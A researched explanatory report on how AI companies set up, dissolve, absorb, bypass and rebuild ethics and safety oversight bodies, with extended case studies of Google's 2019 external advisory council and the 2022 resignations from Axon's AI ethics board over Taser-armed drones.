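# How AI companies' ethics and safety bodies are dissolved and rebuilt

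## What company ethics and safety bodies are, and who can end them

AI companies often ask a group of people, called an *oversight body* here, to judge whether the company's own work is ethical or safe. The group may be a council of outside professors, a research team, an office that writes internal rules, or a few of the company's directors. The company usually creates the group, pays for it and can close it. Between 2019 and 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Axon (the maker of Taser weapons) each closed, reorganized or overrode at least one oversight body, and some later set up a replacement.

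Some of these bodies have "ethics" in their names and others "safety", but the name doesn't determine who can close them. Ethics usually covers discrimination, privacy and effects on particular groups of people, while safety covers accidents, misuse and loss of control over a system. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's public language, found that the company had come to discuss ethics as part of safety and "alignment", the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. The study argues that the newer vocabulary favors technical and compliance staff over people who would bring a wider range of values.

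### Five kinds of body

| Kind | Who appoints it | Who pays | Usual power | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside advisory board | The company, at least at first | The company, directly or through a trust | Advice | The company, by ending the arrangement |
| Internal research team | Research managers | The research budget | Study and advice | Senior management |
| Ethics team working with product groups | Managers in engineering or product | The division's budget | Measurement and advice, sometimes review | Senior management |
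| Central policy office | Senior management | The company's general budget | Rule-writing and review | Senior management or the directors |
| Board committee | The full board of directors | The company | Whatever the full board grants, which can include blocking | The full board |

An outside advisory board consists of people who do not work for the company and whose advice it does not have to follow, though the company usually pays them. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) reports that Axon paid each member of its board $5,000 a year and another $5,000 per meeting attended. Such boards also depend on the company for information, which managers can withhold, delay or bury in a long document.

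An internal research team that studies how the company's models fail can learn a good deal from informal conversations with coworkers. But Schuett and colleagues point out that its members have less protection than outsiders if they argue for something unwelcome, and that senior management or the directors can disband an internal body at their discretion.

Ethics teams that work with product groups must first find groups that will cooperate. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people who did AI ethics work at eight technology companies. One described a team that had its own managers, engineers and designers but no product, and had to search the company for groups willing to work with it. Cooperation often came from people who had a personal interest in fairness and some time to spare.

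A central policy office writes rules for the whole company and checks that people follow them. *Design a system for AI governance*, Microsoft's guide for other organizations, lists an ethics office as one of three common arrangements, along with a chief ethics officer and an ethics committee, and Microsoft recommends combining them. Like any other department, the office depends on the executives above it.

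Board committees have the most direct access to legal authority. Under the California Corporations Code, a board can give a committee of two or more directors most of its authority, though the committee's members "serve at the pleasure of the board". Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, has a similar rule. An amendment by the Delaware General Assembly allows a committee of one director, and Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141* summarizes the statute as letting the board delegate almost all of its authority.

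A company may have only one kind of body. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' published safety policies, gave one company 90% for a board committee that decides on risk and 0% for governing bodies outside the board.

### Advising, reviewing and blocking

A body that *advises* makes recommendations, which the decision-maker may ignore. A body that *reviews* examines work that product teams must submit before release, but its opinion need not be binding. A body that *blocks* can hold a release until its members are satisfied or someone with higher authority overrules them.

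OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* divides these powers for the company's most capable models. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI explained when it updated the framework that the group may recommend release, further testing or stronger protections. The group is guaranteed a place in the process, but its objections are only recommendations.

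*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that control requires an identifiable person who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the action while stopping still helps. Warning, auditing and publishing a report do not meet this standard. The paper compares control to a rocket launch, where the controller polls every station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the countdown. It adds that the power to stop an action is only a claim until someone has used or tested it.

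Few company ethics and safety bodies can make binding decisions. IMD, a Swiss business school, notes that companies hesitate to give a veto to a board made up largely of outsiders. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues could name only one ethics board that made binding decisions, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram posts. They also list ways for advice to carry weight without a veto. Members can publish it or resign in protest, and employees can threaten to leave. These actions put real pressure on a company, although a board can resign en masse only once.

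A formal right of review gives ethics staff some power inside companies, but less than it appears to. At the better organized companies in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues, ethics review had become a normal step before release, like privacy or security review, and reviewers could insist on essential changes. Yet an interviewee at one such company, brought in three months before a major launch, was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." Staff had far more say over measuring a harm than over fixing it, because measurement places little burden on a product team. Several thought this was right, or at least acceptable. One said that product managers should decide, since they also have to weigh a model's cost and its benefit to users.

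### Why companies create them

The most obvious reason for a company to set up such a body is to gain expertise. In December 2025, OpenAI announced a Frontier Risk Council that would bring in experienced cyber defenders to work closely with its own teams, as Coulton reported in *OpenAI* (2025). Such a body can also be meant to encourage disagreement. *Five Considerations for Companies Setting up Digital Ethics Advisory Boards*, by the consultancy BSR, describes these boards as a way to bring in diverse perspectives and make room for debate.

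Companies also want staff and the public to trust them. Schuett and colleagues argue that an external board is a more credible commitment than an internal one because it is more independent and effective, and that having one may make the company look more responsible. They also note that employees who leave in protest can be a serious threat to a company that is short of talent. A respected safety team therefore probably helps with recruitment too. Ahlawat and colleagues take up a less flattering idea from organizational theory, called *decoupling*, in which a company can gain legitimacy from a structure without changing its daily work.

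*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) reviews the argument that voluntary ethics programs reduce outside pressure and help companies avoid stricter rules. That motive is somewhat weaker now that rules exist. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). Laws can also help people inside a company argue for changes. The ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed won changes most easily when they could present a problem as a matter of compliance or product quality, and problems that fitted neither rarely got priority.

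### Delegation and its weak point

All five kinds of body rest on the idea that people who build a product are badly placed to judge whether it should launch, because they have a launch date and a target to meet. In the companies that Ahlawat and colleagues studied, product goals typically ran from two weeks to three months, and an ethics team could seldom promise a result comparable to a 20% gain in the quarter's main metric. A company can correct for this by delegating the judgment to people who are not accountable for that metric.

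Whoever delegates a power can usually take it back. *Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) argues that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority exists only at the top. Delegation can still work informally through a *relational contract*, a promise that no court enforces but that both sides keep because the relationship is worth more to them than anything they would gain by breaking the promise.

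In a simple version of that reasoning, the company gains *G* by overruling its safety team once, the trust the team brings is worth *V* a year, and the company discounts the future at a yearly rate *r*. If overruling the team destroys the trust for good, the company does better to keep its promise as long as *G* ≤ *V*/*r*. For example, if the trust is worth $10 million a year and the rate is 10%, *V*/*r* is $100 million. The company will then accept a delay that costs $40 million, but not if a rival's upcoming release of a competing product raises the cost to $300 million.

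The promise is therefore weakest at the biggest launches, where independent judgment may matter most. It weakens further if the company fears for its survival and gives little weight to the future, or if it can regain the lost trust by announcing a new body a few months later.

Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the directors manage a corporation or direct those who do, unless the statute or the company's founding certificate provides otherwise. An internal team therefore gets its authority from the directors. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), internal auditors report directly to the board, which supports their independence. This protects them from the managers they examine, but not from the directors. *Entrenchment* means any arrangement that makes a body costly or legally difficult to remove, such as a contract,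 a separately funded trust or a special class of shares.

### How a body ends

Suppose a company has a ten-person safety office that checks every new version of its chatbot before release. The office can lose that role in several ways.

- *Dissolution* is the end of the body as a distinct unit, whatever becomes of its staff and tasks. The company abolishes the office, and some of the ten leave.
- *Absorption* divides the staff and tasks among other units. Four reviewers join the chatbot team, three go to security and three to the legal department, and each goes on checking something.
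- *Hollowing out* leaves the name and takes most of the staff, money or influence. The office keeps its web page while eight of its ten posts stand empty.
- *Bypass* leaves the office whole. The chief executive releases the chatbot without sending it for review, or over the office's written objection.
- *Reconstitution* sets up a new or altered body to take over some or all of the old one's tasks. A year after abolishing the office, the company appoints a five-member release council.

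These can overlap, and absorption normally dissolves the body as well, which leads to disputes. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes an absorption in which seven employees moved to other teams. An update to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) records that in August 2026 OpenAI denied having disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, though nobody disputed that senior staff in several existing teams were now responsible for the work.

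Absorption harms a team's work even when everyone keeps a job. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), based on 25 interviews with ethics workers and observation of industry workshops, found that constant reorganizations cut people off from institutional knowledge and from the relationships their work depended on.

Hollowing out and bypass are harder to see from outside. Frimpong calls much of this "ethics suppression", meaning that oversight exists formally but has little practical effect on decisions. Frimpong's listed causes include shorter development cycles, responsibility scattered over many departments, and ethics teams with no power to change a decision. The study compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using governance documents, public statements and reports. Such sources can show that a pattern is plausible, but they can't measure how much influence a team had before losing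 it. The press reports closures more readily than empty posts, so public accounts probably undercount the less visible endings.

### What can last, and on what conditions

A body, its function and its past decisions don't always end together. Suppose the invented safety office had once persuaded the company never to let its chatbot imitate a living person. After the absorption, the office no longer exists, but three departments carry on its function. The rule about imitation may stand for years, or a product manager may drop it at the next planning meeting. In the hollowed-out version, the office still exists but has lost most of its function.

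Real companies show similar splits. Some of the teams that Ahlawat and colleagues describe built fairness measurements into the platform engineers use to test every change. Such a tool could keep running after the people who built it left, but somebody would still have to act on the measurements. At another company, a senior ethics employee was laid off, and a colleague continued some of the work as a volunteer.

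*Durability* means survival through a conflict with the company's interests, and the question needs a separate answer for the body, the function and the decisions. An advisory council that has met for five years without opposing a product has not yet faced the test. Five conditions bear on the outcome, each with a case that tests it well:

- Accepted members, whom staff and the public regard as fit to judge: Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, 2019.
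- Authority over the decisions that matter: Axon's AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board, 2022.
- Job security for people who bring bad news: Google's Ethical AI team, 2020–21.
- Resources that actually arrive: OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company announced in 2023 and dissolved in May 2024, by TNW's account.
- A separate existence from the teams whose work the body judges: Microsoft's ethics and society team, 2023, and OpenAI's Mission Alignment and Preparedness teams, 2026.

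OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the main example of a company rebuilding a safety body. Fortune (2024) reported its creation within weeks of the Superalignment team's end. The examples to examine for entrenchment, or making a body hard to dissolve, are Meta's Oversight Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

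## Who chooses the members: Google's advisory council of 2019

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on March 26, 2019, and closed it nine days later, on April 4, before it had met. By then, more than 2,300 employees had signed a petition against one of its eight members. The council failed because of who sat on it, before anyone could judge the quality of its advice.

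### From Project Maven to the council

The council grew partly out of a staff protest in 2018, when thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone images with AI. *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with 'Anti-LGBTQ' Views Off A.I. Council* (Kowitt, 2019) recounts that Google then said it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI Principles.

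Six months after publishing the principles, Google described three internal groups that applied them. A "responsible innovation" team made the first assessment of a project, senior experts from across the company advised, and a council of executives decided the hardest cases. These groups had completed more than 100 reviews and had held back a general-purpose facial recognition service. Google also promised an external advisory group to complement them, so the outsiders would join a system in which executives already made the final decisions.

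Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, presented the new council at a technology conference in San Francisco. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) lists facial recognition and fairness in machine learning among the difficult questions the members would consider. They would meet four times in 2019, starting in April, and Google would publish a report on the discussions. Walker also said the company wanted to see what agenda the members would set, according to IT Pro's *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI*.

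Five of the council's eight members were academics: the privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti, the mathematician Bubacarr Bah, the language-technology researcher De Kai, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. The others were William J. Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state; Dyan Gibbens, chief executive of the drone and automation company Trumbull; and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google (2019) named them in a document made up of three sentences about the council's purpose and eight biographies. The document included no selection criteria, statement of powers or procedure for replacing a member.

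### Nine days

Acquisti withdrew on Saturday, March 30, writing on Twitter that the council was not "the right forum" for him to work on fairness and inclusion in AI. He declined to explain further.

On Monday, April 1, employees published an open letter demanding James's removal. They called her "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" and cited several of her tweets, including one against the Equality Act, a bill to prohibit discrimination based on sex, sexual orientation or gender identity. By 5:30 that afternoon, 855 employees and 143 other people had signed, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019). The organizers counted more than 1,600 employees by the end of Tuesday, as The Verge's *Inside the Google employee backlash against the Heritage Foundation* reported, and the final total was close to 2,500.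 That was about an eighth as many as the 20,000 who had walked out the previous November over the company's handling of sexual harassment.

Gibbens drew a separate objection because her company developed autonomous systems for the defense industry. Her appointment reopened the argument over military work that Project Maven had started, but the letter asked only for James's removal.

The remaining members had to defend their decision to stay. Floridi wrote on Facebook that inviting James was "a grave error" and that he had recommended her removal, but he kept his seat. Bryson also defended staying, and claimed to know worse things about another member than about James. Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019) reported both remarks and the news on April 4 that Google was ending the council. The company said that "in the current environment, ATEAC can't function as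 we wanted" and that it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

The petitioners had asked Google to remove only James, but Google dissolved the whole council and never explained publicly why it did not replace her instead. Two days earlier, The Verge had pointed out that keeping her would anger staff, while dropping her could anger conservatives who already distrusted the company. Dissolving the council let Google avoid openly choosing between the two groups. In *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible* (2019), James still accused Google of giving in to "a rage mob" and asked how it could now expect conservatives to defend it against regulation.

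### The dispute over who is fit to judge

James and Bryson defended the council from very different political positions. Taken together, their case for political breadth has four steps:

1. Google's products affect people of every political outlook. James noted that the Heritage Foundation itself depended on Google search and YouTube to reach its audience.
2. People are more likely to trust a company's rules if someone who shares their outlook helped to examine them. James had heard allegations that Google suppressed conservative voices, and found the invitation reassuring.
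3. Advisers who think differently from the company notice problems that it misses. According to Bryson (2019), in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, the members were meant to be people whom Google "would never have in house".
4. An adviser has no control over the decision, so including someone with mistaken views costs little, and the other members can challenge those views.

The petitioners started from the people whom AI systems harm:

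1. The harms of AI fall unevenly and follow older patterns of discrimination. Some systems, for example, misidentify transgender people.
2. To judge such a harm fairly, a member has to accept that the people harmed have an equal claim to protection.
3. James's public positions show that she does not accept this.
4. A seat on the council is itself an endorsement. The letter, in the extract published by Boing Boing (2019), rejected the defense that James provided "diversity of thought" and argued that appointing her presented her views as worth including in Google's decisions.

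The argument for breadth supports appointing a conservative, but not James in particular. An employee who helped draft the letter told MIT Technology Review that James was more than just a conservative voice. A conservative who supported laws against discrimination might have satisfied both arguments, though perhaps not the critics on the right whom Google may have hoped to reassure. Some employees who defended the appointment saw it as a political move to reassure such critics.

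James denied rejecting anyone. She wrote of her "absolute unconditional acceptance of every member of the human family", and recalled that white pupils had stuck her with pins when she helped integrate a school in 1961. But her article withdrew none of the positions the letter cited, and a person can sincerely accept others while still opposing legal protection for them.

Those positions are a stronger reason to consider someone unfit to judge harm on some questions than on others. Someone who opposes the Equality Act can still read a table of error rates and see that a face recognition system fails more often on transgender people. The harder question is whether a company should delay a product to fix the problem, and the answer depends on how much weight the harm deserves. The council would have faced many questions of this kind.

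The argument that advice is harmless because it is only advice also weakens the case of the people who made it. A council without formal power has influence only if others believe it. If the people most exposed to a technology distrust the council from the start, its approval can't reassure them, and Google could have hired the experts individually instead. I think this is the petitioners' best point, but the same reasoning applies to conservatives who would have distrusted a council without anyone like James.

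Other critics rejected both tests. In MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, Patrick Lin of Cal Poly wanted trained ethicists and compared the council, which had one philosopher, to a panel on AI law with only one lawyer. In the same article, Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, wanted people who had experienced the harms themselves. She also wanted paid community reviews of products. Bryson replied to the general complaint about expertise that the council was never an ethics board and that its members were meant to have as wide a range of knowledge as possible.

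### Whether a better procedure would have saved it

Google had selection criteria but had not published them. Its staff told Bryson that they had looked for people who knew things the company didn't, came from across broad spectrums, would say bluntly what they thought, and would listen and change their minds. The criteria did not include acceptance by staff or the public, and people known for bluntness are more likely than most to have offended someone.

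Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics program at Santa Clara University, thought that publishing the criteria might have changed the discussion. Publication probably would not have prevented the petition, because the signers objected to James's views and had already heard the diversity argument. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness proposed a stricter rule that would make international human rights law the standard and bar anyone with a discriminatory record. That rule might well have kept James off the council, but it would also have moved the political fight to an earlier stage, when Google had to decide whose record counted as discriminatory.

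A charter could also have helped. Schuett and colleagues list five choices in designing an ethics board: its responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision rules and resources. Google announced the members and left most of the rest vague. If the council had had a charter with a procedure for complaints against members, Google could have referred the petition to the other members, or replaced James under a rule known beforehand. The protest would still have happened, but Google would have had an option other than ignoring it or closing the council.

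More consultation would have had the best chance of changing the outcome. In its *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019), Google conceded that it "had not done enough consultation" on what expertise it needed, the council's role and how it would use the advice. The update does not mention James or the petition. Liz Fong-Jones, a former employee who signed the letter, told Kowitt that staff had been asking Google to involve marginalized people in its discussions of AI. Bryson, a council member, recalled that the email naming the other members came late, and that she put off looking them up.

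If Google had privately asked a few dozen employees about the proposed names, it would very likely have heard the objection to James while the list was still easy to change. But this kind of consultation gives staff an informal veto over a body meant to bring in people unlike them. Google could have consulted them only on the selection criteria, but then it might not have learned of the objection to James until the announcement.

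### A weak test of durability

The council never gave any advice, so Google never had to choose between the council's advice and a product. The council's closure can't show how Google would have treated an unwelcome judgment. Axon's 2022 dispute with its ethics board is much better evidence of how a company responds to one.

People disagreed at the time about what Google would have done with the council. In O'Brien and Lerman's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*, the researcher Ben Wagner described it as part of a trend of "ethics-washing", a show of ethics meant to avoid regulation. Bryson did not believe Google wanted the members only as "a poster on a wall". She expected to spend the whole first meeting testing a draft policy on face recognition, and thought everyone would be less safe without that discussion. Vox doubted that unpaid members could understand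 Google's AI work in four meetings, let alone guide it. The council never met, so the disagreement can't be settled, but reviewing one draft policy in a day is a more realistic task than overseeing the whole company.

The case shows how easily Google could end a body with no charter, no known contract and no record of useful work. It also complicates the idea that employees protect oversight. Staff pressure had helped bring about the AI Principles in 2018, and a year later it led Google to close the council meant to advise on them. According to Common Dreams (2019), the organizers celebrated the closure as their achievement, although Google went further than their letter had asked.

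Employees who apply such pressure may also put their own positions at risk. Later that April, Meredith Whittaker, who led Google's Open Research project and had helped organize the 2018 walkout, accused the company of retaliation, which it denied. According to the AI Now Institute, which she cofounded, she wrote that after the council closed, managers told her that her role would change dramatically and that she would have to give up her work on AI ethics to stay. Her account does not establish that the council was the reason. The job security of internal critics became a much larger issue the following year with Google's Ethical AI team.

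### Outside advice after the council

The three internal review groups continued, as did the workshops and private roundtables that Google had used before the council existed. By its own count, the company took part in more than 100 such events in the year to mid-2019. Google heard many opinions this way, but attendees had no continuing role that let them follow up on what they had said.

Google also hired outsiders for particular questions. Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020) describes BSR's assessment of the human rights risks of a tool that recognizes celebrities in professional video. BSR warned that customers could use the tool for surveillance. The product team adopted BSR's recommendations, including a narrow definition of "celebrity", access only for customers Google had vetted, and a way for celebrities to opt out. This is Google's own account, but it describes specific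 product changes, and the council never had the chance to produce any. Google had chosen both the adviser and the question, whereas Walker had offered the council a say in its own agenda.

A later group, the Equitable AI Research Roundtable, came closer to a standing council. Smith-Loud, Smart and colleagues (2023) evaluated the roundtable, which brought together experts in law, education, community engagement, social justice and technology. Its membership was nearer to what the petitioners had wanted. However, they had asked for representatives of vulnerable communities "at the center of decision-making", whereas Google Research describes the roundtable as a research coalition.

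Outside advice on individual products remained optional. Under Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, reviewers consult "trusted external advisors" if necessary, and a council of senior executives decides any case that might affect several products.

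## Advice a company may ignore: the Axon board resignations of 2022

Axon sells Tasers, which fire electrified barbs, and is the largest US producer of police body cameras. In 2018 it set up an AI and Policing Technology Ethics Board of outsiders to advise it on new products. On June 2, 2022, the company announced that it would develop drones armed with Tasers and station them in schools, and four days later nine board members resigned. Unlike Google's council, which Google closed before its first meeting, Axon's board had worked for four years, and its advice had kept face recognition off the company's cameras.

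### How the board worked

Axon wanted the board to give guidance, "not to formally approve particular products", according to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). The company picked the first members, who then suggested others for the existing board to ratify. By mid-2019 the board had eleven members, including lawyers, computer scientists and people with police or civil rights backgrounds.

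Critics objected to the membership of Axon's board too. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates whom Axon invited declined to join, and about 40 organizations signed an open letter to the board in April 2018. They wanted the board to reject live face recognition on body cameras outright and to give people from heavily policed communities the central place in its discussions. The board regretted that the advocates had declined to join but continued its work without them.

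At their first meeting, the members drew up operating principles that took the form of promises from Axon. When Axon was considering a technology with substantial ethical risks, it would give the board a chance to discuss the pros and cons. Before launching any product that raised ethical concerns, it would discuss the product with the board. Employees with worries could go to an ombudsperson on the board, or to an Axon manager outside the AI team's chain of command.

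Members signed limited non-disclosure agreements, which let them speak freely about a technology once Axon had made it public but not about anything still in development or abandoned. The Policing Project, a center at New York University's law school, drafted the agendas and helped write the reports, and Axon gave it $20,000 toward the cost. The center's director, Barry Friedman, sat on the board and later chaired it.

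In the first year Axon kept its promises, and product briefings took up so much of the meetings that staff began sending short videos in advance. The board's main complaint was that Axon consulted it too late. It once learned of a product shortly before the meeting to discuss it. It urged Axon to come earlier, preferably before designing anything, because changes become more expensive as a design advances.

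### What the board had won

In its first report, in June 2019, the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. It asked Axon not to develop products that match faces against a database. At a minimum, it wanted the technology to be far more accurate and to work equally well across races, genders and other groups before any deployment. It also said that no jurisdiction should adopt face recognition without an open, democratic process.

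Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, accepted the advice. Complex quoted him promising that Axon would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time". The board had also left the question open and planned to return to it if the technology met its conditions.

Axon gave up little when it made the decision, since it was not about to sell a face-matching product. The company had told the board that no employee was working on face matching for a product, and camera batteries could not support continuous scanning through a shift. Axon kept developing software that detects faces so that police can blur them before releasing footage, which the board supported. The promise was still useful because the market leader made it publicly.

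Axon also withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media, supported legislation on license plate readers, and set up a Community Advisory Coalition. The resigning members listed these successes in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) and said that Axon had sometimes rejected their advice.

### The pilot and the vote

In 2021, Axon told the board about ION, a planned Taser module for drones and robots. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) explains why the idea appealed even to skeptics. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so officers facing an armed person often use a gun. A Taser fired from a drone could keep the officer at a distance and save the person's life. The board studied only this use, which it found the most persuasive.

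The board spent more than a year on the question of armed drones. Members designed the most careful pilot they could, then voted on whether Axon should run it, rather than debating armed drones in general. A person would have to decide on every shot, with an officer at the scene and the weapon locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing was within policy. Local legislators would have to approve the program, the public would get video of each incident, and Axon would have to be able to disable drones that a police force misused.

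Axon also paid for a review of research on whether Tasers reduce police violence. Only three studies could say much about cause and effect, and their results were mixed:

- In Chicago, overall use of force rose 10% after officers received Tasers, with no offsetting fall in the use of guns. Force incidents decreased after Axon changed its training materials.
- In the United Kingdom, officers used force 23% more often on shifts with Tasers, although more aggressive officers may have signed up for them first.
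- In Las Vegas, officers chose Tasers over more serious force, but only in a training exercise without real danger.

The board voted eight to four against the pilot. The four in favor pointed out that US police shot and killed more than 1,000 people a year, and thought the safeguards were strong enough for a trial in a few cities. The eight agreed that the drone might save lives, but they did not trust US police to follow the safeguards. The country has about 18,000 police agencies that vary widely in quality, many fail to enforce their own rules, and a successful pilot would lead to wider sales. Axon's engineers could do little about this objection, because a better drone would still go to the same police forces.

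In The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school*, Friedman called the meeting the board's "most fraught." Axon had agreed that the board would publish a full report on its decision, but announced its own plan less than three weeks after the vote, before the members had explained their reasons to the company.

### From the vote to the resignations

In late May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas. The following Tuesday, an Axon employee emailed Friedman to say that the company was going ahead with the drone and would present it as an answer to school shootings. Protocol's *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022) reports that the board had about 48 hours to respond. Friedman called an emergency video meeting and repeatedly urged the company not to proceed.

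On June 2, Axon (2022) announced that it had "formally begun development". It expected a working prototype in 2023 and a complete system in 2024. The new plan differed from the pilot in almost every way that had mattered to the board.

| | Pilot put to the board | Plan announced on June 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | An alternative to an officer's gun | Stopping a mass shooter in under 60 seconds |
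| Location | Police incidents involving an armed person | Schools and other public places, with drones already installed |
| Operator | An officer at the scene | An authorized person who could be elsewhere |
| Cameras | A recording of each incident | The building's camera network, shared live with police |
| Board's part | More than a year of study and a vote | A brief earlier mention, then about two days' notice |

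The board unanimously called the decision "deeply regrettable" in a statement that Axon posted on Twitter the same day. Nine members resigned on Monday, June 6. The Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022) gives the board's size as 13, but Friedman and colleagues later counted 12, which is also the number of votes cast on the pilot.

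The nine objected to both the plan and the way Axon had adopted it. For years they had warned the company against constant live surveillance, which would fall hardest on communities of color, and now it proposed cameras throughout schools. They saw no realistic chance that the drone would stop mass shootings, and feared it would distract people from real solutions. Many thought Axon was "trading on the tragedy" of Uvalde and of another shooting in Buffalo, New York. Axon had also broken its commitment to consult them. They wrote that they had known their role was only advisory, but had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner".

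### Smith's defense

Smith (2022), in *How non-lethal armed drones can help address school shootings*, argued that the alternatives would not work, because Congress would not pass gun laws and an untrained teacher with a gun would probably make a shooting worse. He compared drones in schools to sprinklers, which do not prevent every fire but limit the damage. He proposed that the drones never carry lethal weapons, that a trained and authorized person take responsibility for each use of force, and that an oversight committee review every incident. Axon had already given the board similar principles for the police drone.

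In interviews that appear in Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, Smith also said he spoke at once because, if he waited six months, people would forget the pain of Uvalde and think mainly about what could go wrong with the drones. He denied ignoring the board. In its announcement, Axon had disclosed the majority's vote against police use and asked the members to reconsider the question in light of the shootings. He said the public disagreement showed that "our board is not a whitewash".

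Smith argued that the board should not have the final word because Axon had deliberately filled it with people skeptical of the police. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit, he wrote that if the board could govern the company, Axon would have to add more members sympathetic to law enforcement, which would defeat the board's purpose. He noted that the former police chiefs on the board had supported the drone. He responded to the charge of profiting from a tragedy by saying that there were much easier ways to make money.

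After the resignations, Smith paused the project. Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) quotes his statement, in which he conceded that passion for a solution "led us to move quickly" and described the school drone as "an idea, not a product". But he thought it unfortunate that members had left before Axon could address their technical questions.

Smith is right about the board's composition, because a company that gives advisers a veto will probably choose more agreeable ones. His case for urgency is much weaker. The drone was at least two years away by Axon's own timetable, so a few more weeks with the board would not have delayed any school's protection. The haste mattered only for publicity, and Smith himself explained that people would be less receptive later, when they had more time to think about the risks.

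### Overruled or left out

A company can bypass a body by overruling it or by failing to consult it. An advisory board has to accept being overruled, but failing to consult it is a more serious breach because the company never hears the advice it set the board up to provide.

Axon overruled the board on whether to develop an armed drone at all, which it was entitled to do. Friedman told the Associated Press that the company sometimes took the board's advice and sometimes didn't, and that what mattered was "thoughtful discussion" beforehand. Even on this question the discussion was incomplete, because Axon had the board's vote but not its reasoning.

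Axon did not consult the board about its plan to put armed drones in schools. Members had heard of the idea, which Smith had described in a 2019 book, but they had never evaluated it or proposed safeguards. They had two days' notice of the announcement, which was enough time to protest but not to study how cameras and armed drones in schools would affect students.

The principles promised a discussion before Axon launched a product, but they also applied as soon as it was "considering" a risky technology, and by June 2 it had begun formal development. Smith might reply that he had launched nothing, and the rules did leave a gap. They set no minimum time for consultation, did not require Axon to wait for the board's reasons, and provided no penalty if the company broke its word.

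The resignations suggest that the lack of consultation mattered more than losing the argument. Nine people left, but only eight had voted against the pilot. Mecole Jordan-McBride, a community organizer in Chicago, had voted for it and still resigned. She told The Record that the school plan seemed "fanciful" and not completely thought through.

### Resignation as a sanction

Axon could have quietly replaced one unhappy adviser, but nine resigned together and published their reasons. The company lost most of the board's expertise and the credibility that came with their names. The effect was immediate because reporters were already covering the dispute and Axon still wanted public support for the drone.

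The pause probably had other causes besides the resignations. WIRED's *Axon's Taser-Drone Plans Prompt AI Ethics Board Resignations* dates the company's retreat to Sunday, June 5, the day before the members announced they were leaving. If that is right, the threat of resignation may have contributed. Ryan Calo, a law professor on the board, had said publicly on Friday that resignations wouldn't surprise him, and Smith had said he hoped nobody would leave. Axon also faced critics outside the board, including EFF (2022), a digital rights group that employed one of the nine and had urged people to challenge Smith during the Reddit session. Investors seem to have been a smaller worry, since Axon's share price had risen on news of the drone.

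A threat to resign can work more than once, as long as the company believes it. Resigning ends the members' access to engineers and early plans, which the board had considered the most useful part of its position. The nine who resigned published their report on the drone in January 2023, but by then they could only address Axon as outside critics.

Members could explain their resignations publicly only because Axon had announced the drone. If the company had secretly developed the drone system for schools against their advice, they could still have resigned, but resignation would have been an even weaker sanction because their confidentiality agreements would have let them say very little about why they left.

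Members had a reasonable case for staying, since Axon had asked the board to look at the question again and those who remained during the pause might have influenced what came next, but they would have been lending their names to a process the company had just skipped. Friedman said that outsiders had often attacked members for working with Axon, and that after the board collapsed, civil liberties and racial justice advocates wrote to say they approved of both the work and the decision to stop. Leaving protected the members' reputations for other work. It also cost them at most $15,000 a year each, whereas employees who resign in protest, as some later did at OpenAI, give up their jobs.

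Wael Abd-Almageed, a computer scientist among the nine, concluded that such boards could no longer be merely advisory. Calo wanted the law as a backstop, since a company can set ethics aside when money is at stake. A more modest change would have been a binding rule that Axon could overrule the board only after receiving its written reasons and waiting, say, 60 days. That would have answered the complaint about consultation without giving police skeptics control of the company, but Smith would have missed the moment of public attention he wanted to use.

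### The council and the drones after 2022

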